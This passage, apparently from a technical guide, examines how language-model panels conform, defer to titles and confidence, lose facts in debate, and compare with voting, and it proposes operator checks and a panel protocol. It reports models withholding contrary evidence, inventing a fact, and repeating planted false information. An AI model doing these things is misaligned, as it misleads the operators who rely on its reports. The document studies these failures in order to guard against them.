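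6. List the final decisions that were wrong, and count how many still had a dissenter and how many had one in the blind round. Do the same for the right decisions, because dissent is a useful warning only if it is more common on the wrong ones.
7. Read the flips that occurred in the full discussion but in neither of the other versions. Look for the fact or step that the member says changed its mind, and check it. If the member cites only the number of peers who disagreed, count the flip as deference.

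Even when the correct answers are unknown, the operator can measure how much agreement forms without members seeing each other's answers and how much forms without anyone giving a reason. Suppose 40% of a panel's decisions are unanimous in the blind round, 80% after each member reconsiders alone and 95% after discussion. Discussion then adds at most 15 percentage points of unanimity to what reconsidering alone would produce. If the members cite no new fact or correction for those 15 points, the operator should rely on the blind vote and its margin.

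## Finding out which peers the models follow

A majority vote counts every member equally, but a member that reads its peers' answers can give some more weight than others. This is rational if the weights match how reliable the peers are. An operator therefore needs to know which peers the members follow and whether those peers are more reliable than the rest.

### How much weight a peer deserves

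Suppose a reader starts with even odds on a yes-or-no question. Three peers whose errors are independent then answer it. Two are right 60% of the time and say "no". The third says "yes" and claims to be 95% sure.

Each peer's answer multiplies the odds of that answer by the peer's chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong. That factor is 60/40, or 1.5, for each of the first two peers and 95/5, or 19, for a peer who is right 95% of the time. If the reader believes the confident peer's claim, the odds for "yes" are 19/(1.5 × 1.5), a probability of 89%. If that peer is right only 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5/(1.5 × 1.5), a probability of 40%. "Yes" is the better answer only if the confident peer is right more than about 69% of the time.

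Confidence is thus a good guide only if it tracks accuracy. There is reason to doubt that it does, because models can become more confident during a debate they have even odds of winning. If a model believes a peer that falsely claims to be 95% likely to be right, that peer will outweigh seven others who are each right 60% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the peers make mistakes independently. If the two peers who say "no" always make the same mistakes, they count as one, and the 40% becomes 50%. Discussion creates this kind of dependence. After the twelve-round debates in *Who Convinced Whom?*, three members counted as only 1.02–1.07 independent votes on questions they had initially disagreed on, compared with 1.70–2.10 when they reconsidered alone.

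### Opponents in greater numbers and with better arguments

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one model make a decision after reading five peers' answers and reasons. Some peers had secret instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often the deciding model was right on questions about race and ethnicity when the accompanying text contained the answer.

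| Peers arguing for the wrong answer | GPT-4o | o4-mini | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 2 | 98% | 99% | 96% |
| 3 | 79% | 88% | 77% |
| 4 | 60% | 83% | 46% |
| 5 | 52% | 72% | 8% |

One or two opponents had little effect on these models' accuracy, but it fell sharply once the wrong answer had a majority. Even o4-mini, a reasoning model, lost about 28 points against five opponents.

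These figures may overstate how easily a model gives up its own opinion. The prompt told the deciding model to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents", and the model had not first answered alone. A model that follows five unanimous peers under that instruction may just be obeying it.

Ko and colleagues also varied the opponents' expertise by changing which model wrote their arguments, without naming it. With three opponents, Qwen2.5-14B answered 37.4% of difficult exam questions correctly when the smaller Qwen2.5-7B wrote the arguments and 31.3% when another copy of Qwen2.5-14B did. The larger model may have written better arguments, so the difference may reflect their quality rather than the writer's status.

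A single opponent could gain influence by writing more. When the opponent's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on social-bias questions whose text contained the answer. Accuracy barely changed when the right answer was that the text didn't contain enough information. The longer arguments could also include more claims, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length.

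The opponents' style affected the larger Qwen model but not the smaller one. Three opponents who stressed their credibility, or presented their case as formal logic, lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on exam questions more than three who used no particular style. The comparison may understate the effect, because some of the opponents in the neutral group were also told to sound authoritative.

### Following right answers and wrong ones

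An experiment in which the opponents are always wrong can't show whether a model follows right answers as readily as wrong ones. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested models with both. Four small models each answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, saw the bare answers of six invented peers, and answered again. The six peers either all gave the right answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or were split, with three giving the right answer and the other three each giving a different wrong one.

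| Model | Right answers abandoned: mixed peers | All peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected: mixed peers | All peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Unanimous wrong peers raised harmful changes by 47 points, while unanimous right peers raised helpful ones by 19. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. Part of the gap arises because both increases are measured from the mixed condition, where the right answer already had the most support, so moving to six right peers is a smaller step than moving to six wrong ones. For Mistral, helpful changes rose more than harmful ones.

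The clearer problem is that the models barely distinguished right peers from wrong ones. When a model started out wrong and its peers all gave the same different answer, the model adopted that answer about 52% of the time if it was right and 57% of the time if it was also wrong.

Prompts that encouraged reasoning didn't fix this. Asking the models to think step by step reduced how often they abandoned a right answer when their peers unanimously gave a wrong one, from 63.9% to 36.5%, but also made them less likely to accept corrections. Asking them to reflect before settling on an answer reduced harmful changes to 41.2%, but also reduced helpful ones from 52.7% to 33.4%.

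*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) examined the same distinction in real discussions. It compared 500 human group chats with discussions among three language models, all about versions of a logic puzzle on which cards to turn over to test a rule. The researchers recorded each time a member adopted the majority's answer and whether that answer was better or worse than the member's previous one.

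Groups' scores rose when members switched to a better majority answer and fell when they switched to a worse one. Among the models, a single switch was often associated with whether the group finished above or below its starting average. This is partly arithmetic, because a member that adopts a worse answer lowers the group's score. An operator can therefore learn little from how often members follow the majority without also knowing how good the majority's answers were.

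The balance varied greatly between models.

| Group | Wrong members who ended right | Right members who ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27.1% | 19.6% |
| Copies of Qwen3-4B | 20.6% | 78.7% |
| Copies of Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 62.0% |
| Copies of gpt-oss-20b | 39.3% | 12.2% |

Members can also abandon right answers without any wrong majority to follow. In 543 of the model groups, all three members started with the right answer, yet their average score fell by 0.105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

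### Titles, expertise and track records

Qu and colleagues also gave some peers titles such as "team leader". As the number of titled peers rose from one to five out of six, the models became about 30 percentage points more likely to switch to the titled peers' answer when it was right and 28 points more likely when it was wrong. But the untitled peers always gave the opposite answer, so each added title also added a vote for the titled peers' answer. When the researchers instead added one title to the mixed condition, the share of right answers that the models abandoned rose only from 15.6% to 20.6%.

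A cleaner test holds the answer fixed and changes only its source. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, told four models that up to nine friends, human experts or other language models had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. That answer was right half the time. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine sources had endorsed it.

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine language models |
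|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about as much influence as language models. The figures include questions the tested models would have got wrong anyway, which made up 10–12% of the reading comprehension questions. Nine language models therefore misled the tested models on only a few percent more of these questions, while nine experts misled them on about 25% more.

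When one expert and one language model disagreed, 81–95% of the answers that changed moved toward the expert. When a friend took the expert's place, only 28–40% moved toward the friend. The models evidently deferred to expertise rather than to people in general.

For Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj could also measure the probabilities the model assigned to answers. On reading comprehension, when the prompt said that nine experts had chosen a particular wrong answer, the model's odds on that answer rose by a factor of about 2,900. The factor was 40 for nine language models and 10 for nine friends. A rational reader would make the same changes if the sources were independent and each expert was right about 71% of the time, each model 60% and each friend 56%. Those assumptions are plausible for real sources, but a sentence in a prompt is poor evidence that anyone consulted nine experts.

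A peer's track record is a better reason to trust it than its title. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, three models read identical arguments from a peer whose description varied. The table shows how much each change in description multiplied the odds that a model would choose the peer's answer over its own.

| Change in the peer's description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From member of the public to professor | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
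| From poor to strong track record | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |

All three models gave more weight to a peer's record than to its title, as they should. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. But the record was also just a claim in the prompt, so a false one would presumably have as much influence.

### Peers of the model's own kind

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested whether models prefer peers from their own group. Twelve models worked on nine tasks, and in each trial seven peers gave the same wrong answer. When groups weren't mentioned, the models switched from their own answer to the peers' answer 13.3% of the time. The researchers then told each model which group it and its peers belonged to.

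| Groups | Followed own group | Followed other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green, assigned arbitrarily | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The increase for the model's own family and the decrease for humans were not statistically significant. The color groups give the clearest evidence of a bias, because color is unrelated to reliability. If anything, agreement among related models should usually count for a little less, because Kohli's judges shared somewhat more errors within families.

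A peer that gave the right answer didn't reliably reduce the models' conformity. In Asch's experiments, one such ally made people much less likely to conform. The models followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.7% of the time without an ally, 16.4% with an ally from their own group and 21.4% with an ally from the other group. Asking the models for step-by-step reasoning halved conformity when no groups were mentioned and removed most of the group effects.

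Distrusting the other group looks beneficial in these trials because the majority was always wrong, but it could also make a model reject a correction from a panel member built by another company.

Soffer and colleagues also report that conformity was higher on tasks the models found harder. Bayesian reasoning partly supports this. Suppose a model says "yes" and three independent peers, each right 60% of the time, say "no". If the model is right 90% of the time on such questions, its answer still has a 73% chance of being right. If it is right only 60% of the time, that chance is 31%, and it should switch. But questions that are hard for one model are often hard for its peers too. If the peers are right only half the time on these questions, their answers should carry no weight.

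### Preferring one's own work while giving in to others

Models can also favor their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that models tested on tasks from the research group Epoch AI preferred their own output to better human work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which greater capability didn't reduce this bias and sometimes increased it.

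Models both overrate their own work and give in to a majority, and *Who Convinced Whom?* offers a way to reconcile these two tendencies. The researchers swapped the labels on two texts, so that a model read a peer's response as its own earlier one. The swap multiplied the odds of choosing that response's answer by 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model, while moving the text within the prompt changed them by about 3% at most.

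A model can give its own answer extra weight and still be outvoted. Suppose a model starts at even odds, triples the odds for its own answer, and halves them for each peer that disagrees. One opponent leaves the odds at 1.5, so the model keeps its answer. Two bring them to 0.75, and it switches. The extra weight also fits Ni and Zou's finding that a small Qwen model gave in far more often when it couldn't see its earlier answer.

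The setting also affects which answer a model favors. A model that grades two finished pieces of work faces no majority, and it may prefer the one written in a familiar style. On a panel, a model gives its own answer extra weight, which makes it less likely to abandon that answer whether the answer is right or wrong. The extra weight is therefore justified only to the extent that the model is more accurate than its peers.

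### How the network changes the result

An answer's influence also depends on who sees it. Suppose seven members sit in a circle, three with the right answer and four with the same wrong one. In each round, every member adopts the majority answer among itself and the members it can see.

- If everyone sees everyone, all seven are wrong after one round.
- If each sees only its two neighbors and the three right members sit together, nobody ever changes.
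- If each sees only its two neighbors and the right members are in seats 1, 3 and 5, all seven are wrong after three rounds.

In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) varied these connections among seven agents that judged 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. Each agent stated a judgment and its confidence. A formula then combined each agent's judgment with those of its neighbors, using the stated confidence and a fixed weight for the agent's own view. These are the results for GPT-4o with that weight set to 0.75.

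| Neighbors each agent saw | Final answer right | Rounds to agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 5.1 |
| 4 | 83% | 4.1 |
| 6 | 85% | 3.4 |

The models agreed faster when there were more connections between them. The differences in accuracy may be noise, since the paper says only that standard errors were below 9 points. Han and colleagues warn that dense networks also help a confident mistake spread to everyone, although average accuracy didn't fall here.

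In another arrangement, six agents reported to a central agent, which made the decision. With GPT-4o, the central agent was right 69% of the time when it gave its own judgment no weight, 82% when it gave it a weight of 0.75, and 77% when it ignored the others. The decisions of such a panel depend heavily on which peers the central agent trusts.

The formula doesn't explain all of the agreement. With the weight set to 1, the formula gives neighbors no influence, yet fully connected GPT-4o agents agreed even sooner, after 2.9 rounds. They may have reached similar judgments just by looking at the claim again.

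### Tracing what caused a change

A transcript shows what a member read before it changed its answer, but not which part caused the change. *Who Convinced Whom?* demonstrates several ways to find out.

One method is to remove parts of the peers' messages. Seeing only the peers' answers multiplied Qwen3.5-9B's odds of adopting a disagreeing peer's answer by 1.8, while seeing only their reasons multiplied those odds by 3.7.

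Another method is to make a member answer immediately after reading its peers' responses, before it writes any reasoning of its own. In cases where Qwen changed its answer, this immediate answer matched its eventual one 65% of the time in debate and 22% of the time when it reconsidered alone. The gap was smaller for Llama (52% and 35%) and similar for Gemma (49% and 13%).

A model may change its answer before it forms an explanation for the change. The explanation can still be accurate, since a good argument may settle the question as soon as the model reads it. But an operator who wants to know what caused the change should delete one message at a time and ask the model again after each deletion.

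Researchers with access to a model's internals can also stop it from attending to its peers' messages. Doing so removed the whole effect in Llama and Gemma but only 80% of it in Qwen, which has a second internal route for carrying information forward. An operator who monitors only attention could therefore miss some of the peers' influence.

### A swap test for a panel

An operator can test what a member responds to by changing how its peers' messages are presented while keeping their content fixed.

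1. Collect a few hundred questions with known answers on which two peers disagreed in the blind round. Save their answers and reasons, and remove any remarks about who wrote them or how sure they were.
2. Make two versions of each prompt that differ in one respect. Exchange the names or titles on the two messages, exchange their confidence statements, or reverse their order. To test for self-preference, include the member's own earlier answer and exchange its label with a peer's.
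3. Ask the member to answer each version in a separate conversation.
4. Count how often its answer moves with the label and subtract how often it moves the other way, as in the comparison of public and private answers.

If a model's answer moves toward the peer with the "expert" title on 32 of 200 questions and away from that peer on 8, the net effect is 12%, too large to be chance. The arguments are identical in both versions, so the title must have caused the effect.

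The operator can then check whether a cue has the right amount of influence on a member. Suppose answers marked "very sure" are right 80% of the time and unmarked answers 60%, which correspond to odds of 4 and 1.5. If the two peers' errors are independent and the member has no other way to judge their answers, moving the mark from the peer that answers "no" to the one that answers "yes" should multiply the member's odds for "yes" by (4/1.5)², or about 7. A larger change means the member gives the mark too much weight, and a smaller one means it gives it too little. If marked and unmarked answers are both right 60% of the time, moving the mark should not change the odds.

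## Choosing whether to discuss, what to exchange and when to stop

Members that give too much weight to titles or confident wording may do better without discussion. Voting on their blind answers takes only one response from each member. Discussion takes more responses, so it is worthwhile only if it adds something that the vote can't.

### When a vote is enough

*Debate or Vote* gives a mathematical reason to doubt that discussion adds anything. Its model works like drawing balls from an urn. Suppose five copies of a language model each have an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one. Each copy draws a ball, states that answer and puts the ball back. Every copy then adds one ball to its urn for each of the five answers stated, including its own. On average, three of those answers are right, so the average urn now has six of its ten balls for the right answer. The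 chance of a right answer is still 3/5, as it was before the exchange.

Luck can change the result of a single discussion. If four of the five answers happen to be right, the chance rises to 7/10, and if only two are right, it falls to 5/10. These changes cancel out on average. *Debate or Vote* proves this for any number of rounds and answers, as long as each member's belief in the right answer equals the average among the members it sees.

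The final vote can get slightly worse. In this example, the majority is right 68.3% of the time in the blind round and 66.7% after one exchange. All five urns have changed in the same way, so an unlucky first draw makes every member more likely to be wrong.

Bayesians who receive real evidence do better. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove that if a claim is true, a Bayesian's probability for it rises on average with each observation, unless the observation carries no information. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) gives the same result. In Francetich and Kreps's example, Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded. A loaded die would show a five 20% of the time, and a fair one would do so one time in six. After one throw, her probability that the die is loaded rises to 11.8% if she sees a five and falls to 9.6% if she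 doesn't. If the die is in fact loaded, her probability falls 80% of the time, but its average after the throw is 10.06%, slightly higher than the 10% she started with.

This is consistent with the martingale property, which concerns the average Alice herself expects. She doesn't know whether the die is loaded, so she puts the chance of a five at 17% and expects her next probability to average exactly 10%. Only someone who knew the die was loaded would expect her probability to rise.

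In the urn model, even someone who knew the right answer would expect no change, because the model assumes that a stated answer has the same influence whether it is right or wrong. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this symmetric and "truth-agnostic" interaction. The assumption fails if right answers tend to come with better arguments and members can recognize those arguments, or if a member's answer reveals evidence that the others lack. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) shows that belief in the right answer rises if members' own criticism of what they read favors that answer on average.

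The experiments in *Debate or Vote* mostly favor voting. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven tests on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The table shows average accuracy when every copy saw all the others' answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the blind answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
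| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, the blind vote's lead comes entirely from two mathematics tests. On the other five tests, two rounds of debate averaged 70.3% and the blind vote 69.1%. With three copies of GPT-4, debate and voting differed by less than 2 points on each of four tests.

The urn model doesn't explain all of these results. Members' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round on most tests, as the model predicts, but Qwen's fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. On arithmetic, Qwen's average was already 54% in the first recorded round, compared with 81% for a copy answering alone. Most of that loss apparently happened in the first exchange.

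The results also depended on how the researchers extracted answers from the responses. On grade-school mathematics, the blind vote scored 94.0% and debate 88.7% when members had to give their final answer in a fixed format. With the extraction method of Du and colleagues, the vote scored 67.0% and debate 75.3%. That method can miss correct answers, so part of debate's early advantage may have been an artifact. An operator should set a fixed answer format before comparing the two.

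Making debate more like a vote improved it. When Qwen's copies kept any answer that matched the previous majority, two rounds of debate scored 76.3%, just below the blind vote. When the researchers used the answer key to stop members from abandoning right answers, five rounds scored 82.9%. An operator doesn't have the answer key, but an outside check can sometimes prevent some of these switches.

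To predict whether discussion will help a particular panel, an operator can sort questions with known answers by the result of the blind round. Zhao and colleagues show that the gain from discussion is the sum of three effects.

| Blind round | Questions | Effect of discussion | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 70 | 7 become wrong | −7 |
| Majority wrong, but some member right | 20 | 6 become right | +6 |
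| No member right | 10 | 1 becomes right | +1 |

The three effects cancel out here. If members almost never outvote right answers, discussion can recover few of them, and the operator can skip it to save money.

Newer models may gain more from debate. Zhao and colleagues found no improvement over rounds for Qwen2.5-3B but a lasting improvement for Qwen3-4B. With the same computing budget, debate among four Qwen3-4B agents averaged 74.8% on eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 separate answers. But 2.5 of those 3.2 points came from a single set of 60 moral questions, on which voting scored 30% and debate scored 50%.

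### When members hold different evidence

Discussion can help most when each member has evidence the others lack. A vote counts members' conclusions but can't combine the facts behind them, so it would usually have chosen the weaker candidate on the hiring panels of Mansuri and colleagues.

Models often fail to use this opportunity. Groups of models consistently failed at early versions of hidden-profile tasks, and *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) then introduced HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks in areas like healthcare and organizational planning.

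The simplest remedy is to put all the evidence in one prompt, give it to every member and take a vote. Discussion is worth considering when that isn't possible, for example because the documents are too long or a member isn't allowed to share its source. It may also help members with identical evidence if they can check one another's work, as the panels that solved logic puzzles could.

### Replacing rationality with a condition that an operator can check

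Once members talk, each needs to know how much to rely on the others' messages. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces Aumann's assumptions of a common prior and perfect updating with a condition that an operator can check against past questions.

*Conversation calibration* requires a member's probabilities to match how often the claims turn out true, both overall and separately for each number that the previous speaker might have stated. For example, if a member has said 0.7 about 200 claims and 140 were true, the member is calibrated overall at 0.7, but about 70% of the claims must also be true within each group for which the previous speaker stated the same number.

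| The previous speaker had said | Claims | True |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 50 |

This member is calibrated overall but not conversation calibrated. It should have assigned 0.9 to the claims in the top row and 0.5 to those in the bottom row, so it missed information in the previous speaker's numbers.

Members that meet the condition can't keep disagreeing, because every disagreement makes their predictions more accurate. If the member in the bottom row changes its 0.7 to 0.5, the average squared error on these claims falls from 0.29, for the previous speaker's 0.3, to 0.25. The improvement of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 gap between 0.3 and 0.5, and the same relation holds for any gap. Since the error can't fall below zero, large disagreements have to end.

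Collina and colleagues prove that two conversation-calibrated parties come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, on all but a fraction δ of a long enough series of questions. This matches Aaronson's bound for ideal Bayesians, who are also conversation-calibrated if their prior is correct. The parties' final predictions on those questions have a lower squared error than either party's initial predictions.

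Alternatively, the parties can exchange only the actions they recommend. They agree when each considers the other's action at most ε worse than its own. Under a similar condition, this takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds, which is 100 rather than 1,000 when both ε and δ are 0.1. On larger panels, one central member can be conversation calibrated with each of the others, who are conversation calibrated only with that member.

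An operator can enforce conversation calibration as well as check for it. Collina and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that makes any predictive model conversation-calibrated by adjusting its predictions as the correct answers arrive. The algorithm therefore suits a panel that handles a steady stream of questions and later learns the answers. The guarantee covers the whole series of questions, so the panel can still do badly on any single one.

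Conversation calibration also doesn't guarantee that members pool everything they know. The two people who each tossed a coin and said 1/2 met the condition but never learned whether the coins differed.

### Exchanging answers, probabilities or full responses

The three-coin example of Shi and colleagues shows how much members can lose by exchanging only answers. Alice sees the first and third coins, and Bob sees the second. The coins have weights of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, in order. The table covers the four cases in which the first coin is +1, and the other four are their mirror images.

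| Bob's coin | Alice's other coin | Probabilities stated by Alice, Bob and Alice | Best answer | Answer if they exchange only answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| +1 | −1 | 0.70, 0.85, 0.75 | Yes | Yes |
| −1 | +1 | 0.70, 0.55, 0.45 | No | Yes |
| −1 | −1 | 0.70, 0.55, 0.65 | Yes | Yes |

If Alice and Bob exchange exact probabilities, they reach the best answer every time, because each probability identifies the coins behind it. If they exchange only answers, they make the wrong decision in the third case, but this only lowers their accuracy from 72.5% to 70%, because the evidence in that case is almost evenly balanced.

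The advantage disappears if reasoners distort the numbers they state. Suppose Bob moves every probability 60% of the way toward 0.5, so that he says 0.64 when he means 0.85. Alice expects to hear either 0.55 or 0.85, so she takes his 0.64 for 0.55 and infers the wrong coin. An operator with a record of Bob's past statements could see that 85% of the claims he put at 0.64 were true, and pass on 0.85 to Alice instead.

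If Bob also shifts his numbers toward whatever Alice has just said, 0.64 can reflect different opinions depending on her number, so the correction must account for it. Shi and colleagues prove that, in their model, the two numbers together are enough to recover his real opinion.

They tested this approach on six-by-six mazes. Two agents each saw a random half of the cells, and together they had the whole map. They talked for four rounds before every move, and one wrong move ended the attempt. Four OpenAI models made ten attempts at each of 30 mazes.

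Exchanging stated probabilities instead of proposed moves helped GPT-4.1-mini slightly, but three of the models did about as well or worse. Shi and colleagues then trained a small program on 100 mazes to correct each message using the speaker's probabilities and the previous message. After four rounds, every model's average success rate was at least twice as high with corrected probabilities as with raw ones.

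Part of this gain had little to do with communication. Every maze ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. A simple rule could exploit this by replacing a model's message with even odds on down and right whenever the model favored up or left. For GPT-5.4-nano, this rule did about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better. An operator who corrects a panel's probabilities should also compare the correction with a simple rule, because the correction may only have learned which answers are common.

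An operator without a record of past answers can ask a model the same question several times and send the share of responses favoring each answer. With ten responses per message, GPT-4.1-mini did about as well with this method as with the trained correction, but GPT-5.4-nano did no better than with a single stated probability.

Sending more text didn't help. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano solved almost no mazes when agents received each other's full responses, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it saw the whole map. Mazes may be an unusually hard test for this format, since a description of scattered cells is difficult to combine with a partial map. But the contrast is a good reason for an operator to pool the evidence directly where possible, rather than rely on members to describe it to each other.

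### How facts disappear during discussion

Members may also stop mentioning important evidence as they talk. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, measured this on 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 issues from the news. They split each background text into short factual statements, and GPT-5 marked a statement as critical if omitting it could change the judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position. After every round, a judge model recorded which facts still appeared in the agents' messages. The table covers the news issues in the setup where every agent saw all the others' messages, and it shows the share of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned.

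| Model | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.9% | 43.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 84.9% | 72.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 92.4% | 80.0% | 71.5% |

By the third round, agents had dropped between 21.7% and 72.4% of the critical facts, depending on the model, topic and communication pattern. Discussion caused much of the loss. On the news issues, GPT-4.1 agents dropped 67.8% of the critical facts when they discussed them, compared with 19.2% when they wrote three rounds without reading one another. The facts that survived tended to be more general than those that disappeared.

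Members may stop mentioning a fact that they all still remember and accept. Whether the omission matters depends on how it affects their decisions. Wan and colleagues took moral cases that a single model had judged correctly with the full background and gave them to a panel, which judged 19.2% of them wrongly. They attribute these errors to lost facts. But this selection of cases favors the single model, and the panel might have erred for other reasons, since its agents started with partial evidence and assigned positions.

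Telling agents to be stubborn kept their opinions apart but did little to preserve the facts. Combining different models may also have helped only a little. A panel of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 retained 59.8% of the critical facts on the news issues, while panels that used only one of these models retained 56.2% on average. Wan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that combining different models slows the loss.

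They suggest, but did not test, a shared ledger of the evidence. The operator could keep the ledger outside the conversation and show it to every member in each round. Members could still ignore an entry, but it would no longer be lost if it were carelessly left out of a summary. Including the ledger would make the prompt longer.

The ledger should contain only facts that someone has checked. In another test, Wan and colleagues gave one agent false information about a news story, and 58.9% of the panels' final outputs repeated some of it. GPT-4.1 had recognized all the false stories when it could read the full article.

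### What to save, what to check and when to stop

Saving the blind answers takes almost no effort. Discussion lowers the effective number of votes, and on Shu's panel it removed every sign of dissent from the wrong decisions, so only the blind answers show how divided the members were. The result from the blind answers may conflict with the decision after discussion, so the operator needs a rule for choosing between them. The operator could accept a changed decision only if a checked fact or correction explains the change. This rule will sometimes reject a right answer that members reached by reasoning nobody could check.

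Outside checks should come before members see one another's answers. In Shu's experiment, a small set of test results corrected two decisions in the blind round and none after debate. The model of Zhao and colleagues offers a possible explanation, if we treat a check as a number of extra votes and ignore the members' priors. When four of five members favor the wrong answer, a check supporting the right one must count for more than three votes to change the result. Once the last dissenter has given in, it must count for more than five.

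A conclusive check can overrule the panel at any time, so the timing of a check matters mainly when it is only partial. Verification takes time, and many questions can't be verified. A weak check can also do harm if the panel simply counts its results as extra votes. If 80% of the votes already favor the right answer, adding votes from a check that is right only 70% of the time lowers that share on average.

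The operator should also ask each member for the strongest evidence against its current answer, because members may withhold it, as the reasoning models on Mansuri and colleagues' hiring panels tended to do. But a member that must object may invent an objection, and models are easily persuaded by plausible but wrong arguments. The operator should therefore ask for a fact and its source, and accept "none" as an answer.

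Unanimity is a poor reason to stop, because Shu's panel usually reached it after one exchange with almost no gain in accuracy. In the three-coin example, Alice and Bob agree on "yes" before Alice's other coin has had any influence. Disagreement is also a poor reason to continue. Members with different priors and no new evidence could exchange numbers forever without agreeing, and in *Debate or Vote* the panels' average accuracy fell as they debated longer.

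A better rule is to stop when a round produces no new evidence. *Consilience* (2026) similarly treats stopping as one of several choices to make during a discussion, along with asking for missing evidence and challenging unsupported conclusions. The operator has to decide what counts as new, which is easiest with a ledger of checked facts. Members may need another round to work out what a fact implies, so the operator should also wait until their probabilities have settled. A maximum number of rounds ends the discussion if these conditions are never both met.

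### A protocol for a small panel

Suppose a company wants to know whether a software update caused an outage. The update's code, the server records and the customers' reports are together too long for one prompt, so three models each read one of the three.

1. *Choose between voting and discussion.* If the evidence fitted in one prompt, the operator would give all of it to every model and take a vote. Here it doesn't fit, so the models have to exchange what they find.
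2. *Run a blind round and save it.* Each model gives a probability that the update was to blame, and lists its main facts with the exact lines that support them. The code reader says 0.80, the server reader 0.30 and the customer-report reader 0.70.
3. *Check the facts.* A program confirms that the quoted lines exist. It rejects an error message that the customer-report reader had invented, and adds the confirmed facts to a ledger. One of them is that memory use on a server began to rise an hour before the update.
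4. *Correct the probabilities.* In earlier incidents, updates were to blame in 60% of the cases where the code reader had said 0.80, so the operator passes on 0.60. The records support the other two numbers as they stand. In later rounds, the correction also uses the messages that the model had just read.
5. *Let the models exchange their results.* Each model sees the corrected probabilities and the whole ledger. The prompt asks for honest dissent, to help keep withholding below the threshold at which a panel can no longer correct a wrong majority. The probabilities become 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40, so all three models now think the update was probably not to blame.
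6. *Ask for contrary evidence.* Each model searches its own documents for the strongest fact against its current opinion. The server reader finds that one server had received the update 70 minutes early, and it was the server on which memory use had risen. The program confirms the line, and the probabilities rise to 0.85, 0.80 and 0.85.
7. *Stop when nothing new appears.* The next round adds no confirmed fact and moves no probability by more than 0.05, so the discussion ends. The operator had set a maximum of five rounds.
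8. *Report both results.* The report gives the blind probabilities, the final ones and the fact that changed them. If no confirmed fact had explained the change, the operator would have relied on the blind probabilities.

A panel that stopped as soon as all its members agreed would have ended after step 5 with the wrong answer. The example is invented, and some of its steps are better supported by evidence than others.

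| Step | Tested or inferred | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Vote when members share the evidence | Tested, with mixed results | *Debate or Vote* mostly favors voting, but debate won some comparisons |
| Save the blind answers | Tested as a record of dissent | Shu's panel lost that record in discussion; the rule for choosing between results is inferred |
| Check facts before the exchange | Partly tested | Shu used test results on programs; checking quotations is inferred |
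| Correct the probabilities | Tested on mazes | Part of the gain came from learning which moves were common |
| Keep a ledger | Inferred | Wan and colleagues suggest it |
| Ask for honest dissent | Tested | It increased the gain from discussion in Mansuri and colleagues' experiments |
| Ask for contrary evidence | Inferred | Models on the hiring panels held such evidence back |
| Stop when no new evidence appears | Inferred | Later rounds usually added little or lowered accuracy |

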